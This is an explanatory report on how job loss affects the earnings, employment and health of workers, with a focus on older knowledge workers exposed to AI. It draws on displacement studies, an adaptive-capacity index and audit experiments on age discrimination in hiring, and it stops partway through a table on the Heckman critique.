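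Huckfeldt followed people for ten years in a US household panel covering 1968 to 1997. In the year they lost their jobs, people who changed occupation earned 42 percent less than comparable workers, while those who stayed in the same occupation earned 21 percent less. The earnings of those who stayed recovered within four years, but those who changed occupation were still about 10 percent behind after ten years.

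The comparison does not prove that changing occupation caused the loss. People may switch because employers in their old field turned them down, and those people might have done badly anywhere. Huckfeldt's explanation partly relies on this kind of selection. In the model, firms with skilled vacancies set a minimum skill level for hiring, which they raise in recessions, and unemployed workers risk their skills becoming obsolete. Those who no longer qualify look for less skilled work. Schmieder and colleagues found that changing occupation in Germany lowered pay mostly by moving people to lower-paying employers, so the estimated losses from changing occupation and changing employer overlap and should not be added together.

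If occupation is what matters, returning to financial analysis should bring the analyst's pay close to its expected path by age 59, while leaving for lower-paid work could mean a loss for the rest of the career. This would favor helping displaced workers find jobs in the same field or retraining them for one that pays about as well. Retraining has fewer years to pay for itself at 55 than at 35, and placement in the same field works only if the field is still hiring.

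### Losing the next job too

A layoff also raises the risk of another layoff. Ann Huff Stevens drew attention to repeated job loss in a 1997 study of US households, and *Searching for Job Security and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Jarosch, 2023) models this pattern. In the model, jobs differ in security as well as pay, and workers gradually reach secure, well-paid jobs by moving when they get a better offer. A layoff sends them back to the bottom of this job ladder, where jobs are most likely to end. Each further spell out of work erodes their skills and interrupts their search for a better employer.

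In German social security records for 1975 to 2010, workers with at least three years of tenure lost 21.3 percent of the present value of their expected earnings over the 20 years after a job loss. Jarosch attributes about 45 percent of this loss to time out of work. Employment stayed low for more than a decade because the risk of losing later jobs remained high. Some establishments persistently sent workers into unemployment at a higher rate than others, even after Jarosch adjusted for differences in the workers they employed. In simulations, earnings recovered much faster than they did in reality if all jobs were equally secure or if skills did not erode during unemployment.

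An analyst who starts a new job at 55 would be among the newest staff, and might lose that job at 57 with even less time to find a secure one. Job-search programs would therefore do better to measure how many people are still employed two years later than how quickly they found work. Wage insurance that ended with a second job loss would stop just when the worker needed it. But long searches also lower pay, as the German wage figures show, so a 55-year-old with an insecure offer faces a hard choice about whether to take it.

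### Pay that rises with seniority

Many employers raise pay with length of service. The economist Edward Lazear argued that a firm can gain by paying people less than their work is worth early on and more later, because the prospect of higher pay encourages them to stay and work hard. Suppose the analyst's work is worth $90,000 a year throughout, and the bank pays $75,000 at age 35 and $105,000 at 55. Over a full career, the analyst earns about what the work is worth. But if the bank lays off the analyst at 55, another employer has no reason to pay more than $90,000. The analyst's pay falls by $15,000, or 14 percent, with no change in skill. A 35-year-old laid off from the same bank would lose nothing at first and might get a raise.

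The evidence for this is indirect. In Washington, lost seniority is part of the direct effect, which was large just after the layoff and then shrank, as expected if workers rebuild seniority in the new job. People who changed employers without a mass layoff also had a direct loss of 4 to 5 percent, about half that of displaced workers, so starting again seems to lower earnings even when nobody has lost a job. But the data cannot separate seniority pay from skills that are useful only at the old firm, since both make pay rise with service. The displaced workers were 39 on average, an age at which Lazear's theory implies little or no overpayment, so the 26 percent share for the direct effect may be too low for a 55-year-old.

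Retraining would not restore this kind of pay, because the analyst has lost no skill. Severance pay that rises with years of service would return some of what the worker had given up earlier, and wage insurance would make up part of the loss. The reasons for such payments are fairness and insurance. Lachowska and colleagues quote the economist Robert Hall, who pointed out that when overpaid workers move to normal pay and produce as much as before, they lose income but the economy loses no output. When a layoff ends a good match between worker and employer, the worker produces less in the new job, so the economic case for preventing the layoff is stronger.

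## Are the losses worse for older workers?

On average, workers displaced in their fifties lose a larger share of their earnings than those displaced in their thirties, mainly because fewer of them work again. The evidence is less consistent on whether older workers who find new jobs take larger pay cuts than younger ones. Most of the evidence comes from layoffs before generative AI. The newest US survey covers job losses from 2023 to 2025 but has no question about whether AI played a part.

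### Conflicting results on age

Jacobson and colleagues concluded that losses in Pennsylvania depended only slightly on age, but most later studies have found a stronger relationship. According to Manning and Aguirre, Couch and Placzek found that older workers in Connecticut lost more than twice as much as younger ones. That ratio may exaggerate the difference, because older workers earn more to begin with and the same percentage loss is a larger sum on a higher salary. Bartal, Becard and Bertheau (2024) warn in *Age and the U-Shaped Cost of Job Loss* that this gap in initial earnings partly confounds the early comparisons by age.

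Two European studies avoid this problem by measuring losses relative to earlier pay or to what the worker would have earned. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* covers about 180,000 Swedish workers aged 24 to 60 who lost long-held jobs when their workplaces closed between 1997 and 2014. It matches them to similar workers at workplaces that survived, and counts people without work as earning zero. Earnings were 24 percent lower on average a year after the closure and 8 percent lower after ten years. Older workers lost more than younger ones at every level of schooling, typically by 10 to 20 percentage points, so older generations' shorter schooling does not fully explain the age difference.

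Age is still a poor guide to how much any one person will lose. The Swedish researchers used a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits workers into groups by the characteristic that best separates large losses from small ones, and tested its predictions on closures that were not used to train it. Within nearly every combination of age and schooling, the method identified a quarter of workers who lost more than 30 percent in the first year and another quarter who lost less than 15 percent. Much of the difference came from the employer or the local job market.

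In Germany, the gap in earnings losses between younger and older displaced men widened with time. *Social Security and Life-Cycle Variation in the Cost of Job Loss* (Leenders and Wallenius, 2025) estimates losses by age for men who lost jobs in mass layoffs from 2005 onward. Men displaced at 30 earned 32 percent less after one year and 20 percent less after five. For men displaced at 55, the losses were 46 and 41 percent. The younger men had recovered over a third of their initial loss by the fifth year, compared with about a tenth for the older men.

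Bartal and colleagues, however, found that losses follow a U shape with age in the United States, Germany and Brazil. People in their twenties lost a larger share of their long-term earnings than people in their thirties, and the share rose again from there. Their model, fitted to US data, gives losses of up to 15 percent at age 25, 10 percent at 35, 17 percent at 45 and 25 percent at 55. Young workers lose so much because they miss the years in which pay grows fastest. A study that only compared people under and over 40 would average the heavy losses of the twenties with the lighter losses of the thirties, so age could easily appear to matter little.

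Part of the rise at older ages in the US data comes from how the losses are added up. Davis and von Wachter count 20 years after the job loss for people up to age 40, but only 10 years for those aged 51 to 60. Losses are largest in the first years, so a shorter period gives a higher percentage loss. In the earlier example of a manager on $100,000, counting 10 years instead of 20 raised the loss from 12 to 15 percent, although the yearly losses were identical. The shorter period can't be the whole explanation, because Bartal and colleagues used 10 years at every age for Germany and Brazil and still found the U shape.

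### Lower pay or no job?

The sample helps explain the Pennsylvania result. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009), which later used the same records, describes the original restrictions. Jacobson and colleagues kept only people born between 1930 and 1959, so nobody was older than 56 when they lost their job, because the records contained nothing about company pensions or other routes into retirement. They also required some earnings every year, which excluded anyone who, say, lost a job at 50 in 1982 and never worked again. The study could therefore show how age affected the earnings of people who stayed in work, but very little about how it affected the chance of working at all.

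*Too Old to Work, Too Young to Retire?* (Ichino, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2014) uses Austrian records to compare workers aged 45 to 55 with workers aged 35 to 44 whose workplaces closed between 1982 and 1988. The study matched 6,630 of these workers to people whose workplaces stayed open and who had similar pay and the same sex, age, industry, region, type of occupation and employment history. Among those who found new jobs, daily pay fell by almost the same amount in both age groups. But in the first two years, the older group's employment rate fell by 3.8 percentage points more than the younger group's, with each group measured against its matches.

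In Sweden, too, the workers who lost most were mainly those who stopped working. Lower pay in a new job mattered more for people with moderate losses. The hardest-hit tenth lost 46 percent of their earnings in the first year and the equivalent of almost two years' pay over seven years. This group was older and less educated than average, and had worked longer for the same employer. Few of the displaced workers in the study moved to another part of the country for work.

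Lost employment probably doesn't explain the whole age difference. Leenders and Wallenius found that in Germany, earnings losses rose more steeply with age than employment losses did, so older men who went back to work probably took larger pay cuts too. The Austrian result is also weak evidence about professionals because the records cap the pay of roughly the top tenth of earners. A manager whose salary fell but stayed above the cap would appear to have lost nothing.

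Researchers can also understate older workers' losses by choosing the wrong comparison group. If a man loses his job at 60 in 2015 and the comparison group's average earnings for 2016 include many 68-year-olds who have already retired, researchers will underestimate what he would have earned had he kept his job, and therefore his loss. When Leenders and Wallenius deliberately used this kind of comparison, estimated long-run losses stopped rising with age at about 50. When they compared each man with others of the same age, the losses kept rising until at least 58.

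### Working again after 55

In its latest displacement survey, published in August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.3 million long-tenured workers who had lost their jobs between 2023 and 2025, 746,000 more than in the previous survey, for 2021 to 2023. Of these 3.3 million workers, 44 percent lost their jobs because the employer abolished their position or shift, 33 percent because their workplace closed or moved, and 23 percent because there was too little work.

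| Age | Share working again in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| 25 to 54 | 72.9% |
| 55 to 64 | 57.3% |
| 65 and over | 38.6% |

All three rates were close to those of January 2024, two years earlier. The gap of nearly 16 percentage points between the first two groups is also close to what the economist Henry Farber found in 2017. According to Manning and Aguirre, he found that displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 points less likely to be working again than those aged 35 to 44. Occupation made much less difference than age. About 65 percent of people displaced from management, professional and related jobs were working again, the same as for production and transportation workers.

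Among people of all ages who had lost a full-time job and found another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent in the previous survey. Inflation may account for some of the fall, because wages rose unusually fast in 2021 to 2023, which made it easier to match an old salary in dollars, though not in buying power. The decline was in the pay of new jobs, since the overall re-employment rate hardly changed, at 66.1 percent compared with 65.7 percent.

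These percentages have no comparison group. Some people in their early sixties would have stopped working by January 2026 even if they had kept their jobs, and the survey cannot separate them from people who wanted work and couldn't find it. Among displaced men aged 55 to 64, the share who had left the labor force fell by 17 percentage points, to 19.6 percent. Since re-employment in that age group changed little, more of these men may have kept looking for work instead of retiring. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics bases such figures on few respondents, so they can change a lot between surveys.

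The effect is still large in studies that have a comparison group. Chan and Stevens (2001), in *Job Loss and Employment Behavior of Older Workers*, used the Health and Retirement Study, a US survey that follows people over 50 for many years. Four years after losing a job at age 55, workers were 20 percentage points less likely to be employed than similar workers who had not lost one. An earlier version of the research, *Job Loss and Retirement Behavior of Older Men* (1999), shows how such a gap can last. Men in their fifties who lost a job had about a three in four chance of returning to work, but those who returned were at first much more likely to leave work again than men who had not recently lost a job. The employment gap lasted at least seven years.

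Manning and Aguirre cite research by Gathmann and colleagues on how the effects of large layoffs in Germany spread through the surrounding area. Four years after a mass layoff, employment among workers aged 51 to 65 was 3.4 points lower, while workers under 50 lost almost nothing because they were readier to move elsewhere. The 3.4 points are probably an average that includes many local workers who had not lost a job in the layoff itself, so the figure is not comparable with the 20 points that Chan and Stevens found.

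### Early retirement and pensions

Over ten years, the two Austrian age groups lost the same amount of employment, about 14 percentage points on average for men and almost 17 for women. The older group lost more at first, the two were level after five or six years, and by the ninth and tenth years the younger group was losing 4.8 points more. The pattern reversed because the matched older workers who had kept their jobs were retiring, which left less employment to lose, and not because displaced older workers had found jobs.

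Ichino and colleagues used a job-search model to study why older workers' employment fell so much at first. In the version that best fitted the data, older workers were no more likely to lose a job and no less likely to receive an offer than younger ones. They were much more likely to retire early, especially from unemployment, which Austria's rules at the time made attractive. The economists concluded that retirement incentives, more than weak demand from employers, kept older people out of work.

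That conclusion is less secure than the employment figures. Ichino and colleagues could not use their model to separate a shortage of job offers from a lack of effort in looking for them, so they relied on a separate survey, which showed that older unemployed people searched less. People may search less because they have a pension to fall back on or because employers keep turning them down. The conclusion may also apply less to the United States, where few 55-year-olds could retire on the terms available in Austria in the 1980s.

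In a study of industrial workers after mass redundancies, Oesch (2023) found that many in their late forties and early fifties did badly because they were too young to retire early and found it hard to start again. According to Leenders and Wallenius, research on Norway by Salvanes and colleagues, which covered the whole working life in five-year age groups, found that early retirement played a particularly large part in late-career losses, while lost skills mattered more for young workers.

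Job loss can delay retirement as well as hasten it. Leenders and Wallenius modeled the German system, in which pensions depend on earnings over the whole career and can be claimed from age 63. In the model, high earners normally retire early because they can live on savings. Those who lose their jobs spend some of those savings while out of work, then postpone retirement to rebuild them. Low earners have little to rebuild, and the lower wage they face after job loss gives them less reason to keep working, so they tend to retire sooner. In the German data, employment losses shrank for men displaced at 58 or later, which suggests that on average they delayed retirement slightly.

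In the model, the usual explanations of earnings scars also account for less of the loss at older ages. Slow job search, the loss of a good position on the job ladder and the erosion of skills together explain 89 percent of the lifetime income lost by a man first displaced at 30, but only 51 percent at 50 and 46 percent at 60. The rest comes from factors that change with age, including a falling chance of finding a job and the rules on benefits and pensions. Unemployment benefits reduce the loss, because Germans can draw them for up to 24 months from age 58, compared with 12 months below age 50. The pension system increases the loss for men displaced after 55.

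### The same layoff at 35 and at 55

Suppose two managers, aged 35 and 55, each earn $100,000 and lose their jobs in the same mass layoff. Both had planned to work until 65, and pay growth and the discount rate are the same as in the earlier example. The table shows the present value of each loss and, in brackets, the loss as a share of remaining career earnings.

| | Age 35 | Age 55 |
|---|---|---|
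| Working years left | 30 | 10 |
| Earnings without the layoff | $1,806,000 | $845,000 |
| Loss with the same yearly pay gaps | $205,000 (11%) | $124,000 (15%) |
| Loss at the modeled rate for each age | $181,000 (10%) | $211,000 (25%) |

The third row shows what happens if both managers find new work and fall behind each year by the same amount as the manager in the earlier example. The younger manager loses far more money because the gap lasts three times as long. The older manager's loss is somewhat larger as a share of what each had left to earn.

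The last row uses the 10 and 25 percent losses from the model by Bartal and colleagues. Here the 55-year-old also loses more in dollars, despite having a third as many years left. The 35-year-old's figure is probably a little high, because the US data behind it cover only the first 20 years after a job loss. Counting only those years would reduce it to $142,000.

A small risk of never working again is enough to explain the difference between the two rows for the older manager. Someone who finds a new job on the path in the third row loses $124,000, while someone who never works again loses the full $845,000, before any benefits or pension. If one 55-year-old in eight never returns to work, the average loss is about $214,000, or 25 percent. If one in five never returns, it is about $269,000, or 32 percent. Most people lose much less than the average, and a minority lose nearly everything they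 expected to earn.

The loss also depends on when the worker planned to retire. If the older manager had planned to stop at 60, never working again would cost $463,000 instead of $845,000. Wage insurance would help the 55-year-old who accepts a job at $80,000 but would pay nothing to the one who gets no offer.

### Health and life expectancy

Sullivan and von Wachter linked the Pennsylvania earnings records to US death records up to 2006, for men who had spent at least six years with one employer. In the years just after a job loss in the early or mid-1980s, displaced men's death rates were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. Twenty years later they were still 10 to 15 percent higher. If that difference lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would live 1 to 1.5 years less.

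Sullivan and von Wachter estimated an effect of similar size when they compared whole firms, which suggests that the effect did not arise because employers laid off men who were already ill. Von Wachter and others applied the same check to earnings.

The loss of life expectancy, by contrast, was largest for men displaced in their thirties and forties and smaller for men displaced in their fifties. For those who lost their jobs after 60, the long-run effect was close to zero. Older men had Social Security, company pensions and Medicare (the public health insurance that starts at 65), and disability benefits became easier to obtain from 55. They also had fewer years of lower earnings ahead of them.

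Losing a job still raises a 55-year-old's risk of death in the short run. Death rates rose by 50 to 100 percent at every age in the first years after displacement, and because older men already have higher death rates, the same percentage increase means more deaths among them. Lower long-run earnings could account for half to three-quarters of the lasting increase, and less stable earnings for much of the rest. Sullivan and von Wachter could not observe which workers lost health insurance, a loss that matters more in the United States than in countries where everyone is covered.

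They also value the lost year and a half of life at about $100,000, based on $5 million for a whole life, a common kind of figure in US policy analysis. That is on top of about $200,000 in lost earnings for the average displaced man in their sample. These figures may be too high for office workers laid off in better times, because the Pennsylvania job market was so bad. Savings probably matter as well. Manning and Aguirre cite a 2006 study by Gallo and colleagues in which older workers with below-median wealth had lasting symptoms of depression after losing a job.

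## Are knowledge workers better protected?

Knowledge workers have some protection, but it is stronger against losing a job than against the effects of losing one. US college graduates lose their jobs less often than other workers, and professionals tend to have savings and skills that make a job search easier. Yet some studies find that educated or white-collar workers who lose a job take a larger percentage pay cut than other workers. These studies cover job losses from before generative AI. The newest research on AI rates how well whole occupations could cope with layoffs, so it is a poor guide to an individual older worker's prospects.

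### Savings, skills and large job markets

Professionals usually have more money to fall back on. Manning and Aguirre found that savings tend to be higher in the occupations most exposed to AI, and they cite research showing that people with more savings are under less financial strain after a job loss and can search for longer. Danish households that lost a job cut their spending by only 30 percent of the lost income, and savings accounted for half of that cushion. But most studies find that a longer search raises later pay slightly or not at all. Savings therefore protect living standards but do little to prevent a long-term loss of earnings.

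Transferable skills affect pay more directly. Manning and Aguirre report that Nawakitphaitoon and Ormiston found 1 to 4 percent smaller earnings losses among displaced workers whose skills were 10 percentage points more transferable. Neffke and colleagues found that displaced workers who moved to more skilled work caught up within seven years with what they would have earned without displacement, while those who moved to less skilled work never did. General skills therefore help a displaced analyst only if a nearby employer needs them.

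Such an employer is easier to find in a large labor market. Moretti and Yi (2024), in *Size Matters*, used US payroll records to follow 423,000 workers who lost their jobs when 120,000 firms closed between 2011 and 2017. They defined a labor market as one industry in one commuting area. Because able workers may gather in big cities, they compared workers in larger local industries with workers in smaller ones in the same commuting area. The two groups had similar earnings before the closures.

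After losing their jobs, workers in larger markets did better, and the advantage was greater for graduates. Moretti and Yi compared a market near the top of the size range, with about 13,000 workers, to one near the bottom, with 115. Graduates in the larger market were nearly 11 percentage points more likely to find a job within a year, and their earnings held up about 19 percent better. For people with a high school education or less, the advantages were 7 points and 7 percent. Moretti and Yi think graduates benefit more because their work is more specialized. A computer scientist who specializes in AI needs a firm that wants that specialty, whereas a janitor can do much the same work anywhere.

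These results show that graduates gain more from a large market, but not that they lose less than other workers overall. They also come from single firms closing during a long economic expansion. An analyst whose bank fails can apply to other banks in the city, but if every bank there cuts analysts in the same year, the analyst must compete with many other job seekers. Moretti and Yi cite a German study by Haller and Heuermann in which competition among job seekers outweighed the benefits of living in a dense area.

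### White-collar workers after Austrian closures

In Austria, displaced white-collar workers lost more than displaced blue-collar workers, and the difference lasted. In *Does the color of the collar matter?*, Schwerdt, Ichino and colleagues (2010) used the same records and closure years as the age comparison by Ichino and colleagues. They matched 5,570 displaced workers aged 35 to 50 to similar people whose workplaces stayed open. Austrian law classifies every employee as white- or blue-collar, so the researchers did not have to classify them.

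| Loss relative to matched workers | White-collar | Blue-collar |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, years 1 to 5 | 23.1 points | 14.9 points |
| Employment, years 6 to 10 | 13.7 points | 4.6 points |
| Daily pay of those in work, years 1 to 5 | about 8% | about 2% |
| Daily pay of those in work, years 6 to 10 | about 8% | under 1% |

Blue-collar employment initially fell slightly further than white-collar employment but recovered much faster. Schwerdt and colleagues attribute the difference to seniority pay and firm-specific skills, which they think matter more in office work, where output is harder to measure than in piecework.

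However, the Austrian white-collar category includes clerks and most salespeople as well as managers, and Schwerdt and colleagues did not separate them. The losses may therefore be more typical of bookkeepers than of lawyers. But the cap on recorded pay could hide losses among senior professionals.

### Graduates' pay after a layoff

In *Earnings dynamics*, Braga (2018) found that more educated workers in the United States suffered larger wage losses after displacement. Braga used a survey that has followed one generation of Americans since 1979, when they were 14 to 22. According to Manning and Aguirre, the losses were 20 percent for people with a bachelor's degree and 3 percent for high school dropouts.

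Braga attributes this to employers being unable to observe workers' ability directly. They treat a degree as a sign of ability, so they train graduates more early in their careers, and graduates' pay then grows faster. A past layoff suggests low ability to them, so it does more damage to graduates, whom they had assumed to be more able.

If stigma explains the American result, graduates should lose less when a whole firm shuts, because a closure gives other employers little information about any one worker. But the Austrian white-collar workers lost a lot in closures. Stigma may still explain part of the American result, but firm-specific skills and seniority pay look like better explanations for the Austrian losses.

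### Technical skills that go out of date

Skills can also lose value while the worker still has a job. Hombert and Matray studied skilled workers who joined the information and communication technology industry during the late-1990s boom in *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (2026). In an earlier version, *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation* (2021), they reported that French entrants earned 5 percent more than similar people in other industries when they started, but 6 percent less fifteen years later. Their pay had therefore grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly.

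Hombert and Matray conclude that the entrants' skills went out of date unusually fast. Neither job losses nor the industry's later bust explained the gap, which was largest in science and engineering occupations. The entrants were young people starting their careers, so the 6 percent is not an estimate of what a laid-off 55-year-old would lose. The finding does show that experience gained at the center of a technology boom can end up worth less than experience gained elsewhere.

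In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) measured how fast employers' requirements change by comparing millions of US online job ads from 2007 and 2019. They counted a skill as new if it was common in 2019 but absent, or at most a twentieth as frequent, in 2007. Even within the same employer and occupation, about 29 percent of the 2019 ads asked for at least one new skill. The share was 47 percent in computer and mathematical jobs and under 20 percent in education and law.

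Their model treats a career as a race between learning and obsolescence. In simplified notation, a worker's earnings in year *t* are

*w* × (*H* + (*t* − 1)*a*) × (1 − Δ)ᵗ⁻¹

where *w* is the pay rate in that career, *H* is the skill the worker brings from college, *a* is what the worker learns each year, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Suppose two graduates start at 100 and learn 4 points a year. After 25 years, the one in a career where Δ is 0.5 percent earns 176, and the one in a career where Δ is 1.5 percent earns 137. They learned equally fast, but more of the second graduate's knowledge went out of date.

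US survey data for 2009 to 2017 fit this pattern. Computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45 percent more than graduates in other subjects early in their careers, but 33 percent more at age 50. The advantage of a business degree shrank from about 38 to 20 percent. Obsolescence had therefore reduced these graduates' advantage without removing it. Deming and Noray also cite the collapse in demand for Flash skills after Apple stopped supporting Adobe Flash. Programmers' wages did not suffer because they quickly learned other tools.

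Keeping up with new skills may be harder for someone who has to find a new job. About 41 percent of ads for technical jobs asked for new skills, both for beginners and for people with at least 12 years' experience. In other occupations, the share was 29 percent for entry-level jobs and 24 percent for jobs requiring four or more years' experience. An engineer who is laid off has to meet the requirements in the ad, while one who stays with the same firm can often leave a new programming language to colleagues, and the firm may value the engineer's judgment enough not to mind.

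### Why findings on education conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers estimate the loss. Schwerdt and colleagues contrast their Austrian result with a 1987 US study by Podgursky and Swaim, in which white-collar workers lost less than blue-collar workers. That study compared pay before and after displacement, without estimating what workers would have earned if they had not been displaced. In Austria, blue-collar pay was growing more slowly even at workplaces that stayed open. A before-and-after comparison would count some of that slow growth as an effect of the closure, and would miss the raises that white-collar workers would otherwise have received. On the Austrian estimates, this method would shrink the white-collar disadvantage in pay in years 6 to 10 from about 7 percentage points to about 3.

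Studies also differ in which displaced workers they count. Braga measured wages, which leaves out people who have not found work. The Swedish study of workplace closures counted people without work as earning zero, and according to Manning and Aguirre it linked more education to smaller losses. Both results could be true if graduates take larger pay cuts but find jobs more often. International studies from 2002, summarized by Schwerdt and colleagues, give this some support. Educated workers had less joblessness after displacement in the United States, Canada, France and Belgium, though more in Germany. Austria remains an exception, since white-collar workers there did worse on both pay and employment.

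Which of two workers loses more can depend on whether the loss is measured in dollars or as a percentage of pay. A manager whose pay falls from $100,000 to $90,000 loses $10,000, or 10 percent, while a clerk whose pay falls from $40,000 to $34,000 loses $6,000, or 15 percent.

An average for displaced workers also leaves out how often each group loses its jobs. *Job Displacement in the United States by Race, Education, and Parental Income* (Shiro and Butcher 2022) uses a long-running household survey to study job losses between 1989 and 2019. Workers without a bachelor's degree were 67 percent more likely to be displaced than those with one, according to a summary by Brookings, which published the study. If, for illustration, 3 percent of graduates and 5 percent of other workers lose a job each year, and displacement costs the graduates 20 percent of their pay and the others 15 percent, the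 average expected loss is 0.6 percent of pay for graduates and 0.75 percent for the others. In this example, graduates are safer overall, even though a displaced graduate loses more. If AI raised graduates' risk to 5 percent a year, their expected loss would rise to 1 percent, more than that of other workers.

### An index of who could adapt

Manning and Aguirre tried to combine several kinds of protection in one measure. Their index of adaptive capacity scores how well workers in an occupation could manage a move to new work after losing a job. It covers 356 occupations, which account for about 96 percent of the US workforce, and has four parts:

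- Net liquid wealth is the median worker's wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debt.
- Skill transferability is how closely the occupation's skills match those needed in other occupations. Large occupations count for more, as do those that official projections expect to grow between 2024 and 2034.
- Geographic density is how many workers per square mile there are in the areas where the occupation's jobs are located.
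- Age is the share of the occupation's workers who are 55 or over. A larger share lowers the score.

To combine the parts, Manning and Aguirre limit extreme values, then express each part as a number of standard deviations above or below the average. They reverse the sign for age, average the four numbers with equal weight, and rank the occupations. An occupation that is 1.5 standard deviations above average for wealth, 0.8 for skills, 0.6 for density and 1.0 for its share of older workers would get (1.5 + 0.8 + 0.6 − 1.0) / 4, or about 0.48. With an average share of older workers, it would get about 0.73. The final score is a percentile, so an occupation at 75 has more adaptive capacity than the occupations of 75 percent of US workers.

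Manning and Aguirre then compared these scores with AI exposure. The most exposed quarter of the workforce, 37.1 million people, work in occupations with an exposure score of at least 46 percent. Of these, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, and 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce studied, work in occupations in the lowest quarter for adaptive capacity. The remaining 4.5 million fall in between.

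| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity (percentile) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 29 | 53,000 |
| Insurance sales agents | 53% | 24 | 469,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants* | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |

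*Except legal, medical and executive.

Most of the 6.1 million do clerical or administrative work. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 86 percent are women. Analysts and payroll clerks are both knowledge workers, so the index is good evidence that protection varies within the category. The divide between professional and clerical work persisted when Manning and Aguirre changed how they built the index. Some well-paid occupations, including accountants and computer programmers, scored only in the middle of the highly exposed group because their skills are more specialized or their workforces older.

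The index is less reliable as a forecast of how displaced people would fare. Manning and Aguirre weighted its components equally for simplicity instead of estimating the weights from displaced workers' later earnings. The index therefore gives wealth as much weight as skills, although the evidence that wealth raises later pay is weak. In the latest US displacement survey, professionals were no more likely than production workers to be back at work.

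The scores may also overstate workers' prospects when related occupations are shrinking. Manning and colleagues note that most of the underlying evidence comes from local layoffs, so the index may work best when one worker loses a job and related occupations are stable. Financial analysts score well partly because other occupations need similar skills. If AI reduces hiring in those occupations too, analysts will have fewer jobs to move to, even though their skills are just as transferable.

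The score's main weakness for older professionals is that it is the same for everyone in an occupation. Manning and colleagues give the example of two computer network architects, whose occupation scores at the 99th percentile. One is 30, has worked in several industries and lives in San Francisco. The other is 56 and has spent a whole career at one small company in a smaller market. The older architect probably has far worse prospects, because displaced workers over 55 return to work much less often than younger ones.

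The age component can even be misleading for such a person. It measures how many colleagues are 55 or over, so a 58-year-old gets a higher score in a young occupation than in an older one. Manning and colleagues suggest that governments could use measures like this to help decide who qualifies for job-transition programs. A program that relied on occupation scores alone would reach many clerical workers who need help but could turn away the 56-year-old architect.

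## Do employers discriminate against older applicants?

Employers often discriminate against older applicants in the jobs that researchers have tested. In experiments with fictitious applications, older applicants usually get fewer replies than younger ones with similar qualifications. The gap is clearest for women and for people in their sixties, and less certain for men. These experiments mostly covered office, sales and security jobs before employers had generative AI, so they are weaker evidence about a senior professional looking for work now. Tests of AI systems that choose between applicants are much newer, and their results conflict.

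### How an audit study works

Older people take longer to find work. Employers may be turning them away, but older people may also consider fewer kinds of job or hold out for higher pay. Audit studies isolate the employer's part. Researchers invent applicants with matched qualifications, randomly vary one trait, such as age, and send the applications to real job openings. They then compare callback rates, the share of applications that draw an interview request or other positive reply.

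Most of these experiments measure only callbacks, because the applicants are fictitious and cannot attend interviews. Callbacks probably still capture most of the difference in treatment. In a 1999 US experiment on age that sent real people to apply, about three-quarters of the difference arose before the interview.

Age discrimination in hiring is harder to test for than race discrimination. A researcher can signal a different race by changing only the name on a CV, but a 60-year-old normally has decades more experience than a 30-year-old. If both CVs list ten years of work, an employer may reject the older applicant for seeming to hide something. If each lists a full career, the applicants differ in experience as well as age.

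Earlier researchers mostly gave older and younger applicants the same work experience. In one US experiment from 1997, the older applicants' CVs listed raising children or teaching in a high school for the missing years. Lahey (2008), who studied women, listed only the last ten years of work for every applicant, as three personnel professionals had recommended.

### The 40,000-application experiment

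Neumark, Burn and Button (2015), in *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?*, tested whether it matters how much experience fictitious older applicants list on their CVs. They downloaded more than 25,000 real CVs from a job site and found that listed experience rose steadily with age, with no sign that older people cut it off at ten years. They then gave some of their older applicants a full work history and others the same short history as the young applicants.

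For the experiment, the three economists answered 13,371 job ads in 12 US cities in 2014, sending three applications to each, over 40,000 in all. The applicants were aged 29 to 31, 49 to 51 or 64 to 66, and employers could work out their age from the year they graduated from high school. Women applied for administrative jobs, such as secretary or receptionist, men applied to be security guards or janitors, and both applied for retail sales jobs.

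| Callback rate | Age 29–31 | Age 49–51 | Age 64–66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative jobs, women | 14.4% | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Sales, women | 28.7% | 25.9% | 18.4% |
| Sales, men | 20.9% | similar | 14.7% |
| Security, men | 24.3% | about 21.5% | about 21.5% |

Across all the jobs, callbacks were about 18 percent lower for the middle group than for the youngest and 35 percent lower for the oldest. Administrative work, the closest of these jobs to knowledge work, had the steepest decline. In those jobs, a woman of 30 needed about seven applications per callback, a woman of 50 about ten, and a woman of 65 about thirteen. Neumark and colleagues calculated that, all else equal, a 35 percent lower callback rate would make a spell of unemployment about 54 percent longer.

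Whether older applicants listed a short or a full career made almost no difference to their callbacks, except for janitors. Older janitors with short histories got far fewer callbacks than young ones, while those with full histories got about as many. So giving older and younger applicants equal experience probably did not create the earlier experiments' findings, at least in jobs where a tenth year of experience is worth little more than a fifth year. The missing years could matter more in professional work.

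Ichino and colleagues blamed early retirement incentives more than employers for keeping older Austrians out of work. In the American experiment, every applicant searched equally hard, yet the older ones heard back less often. The countries and decades differ, but the experiment gives good reason to doubt that the incentives are the only cause.

### The Heckman critique

The economist James Heckman pointed out that callback rates can mislead even when CVs are perfectly matched. Employers care about things a CV does not show, such as reliability or the quality of past training, and these may vary more in one group than another. They probably vary more among older people, who have had longer to make different choices.

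In simplified notation, the chance of a callback is

Φ((*q* + γ − *c*) / σ)

where *q* is the quality shown on the CV, *c* is the standard the employer requires, γ is the penalty for being older (zero for young applicants), σ is the spread of the qualities the employer can't see, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. Suppose the employer requires a score of 60 and has no bias at all, so γ is zero. The spread is 10 for young applicants and 15 for older ones.

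| | CV scores 50 | CV scores 70 |
|---|---|---|
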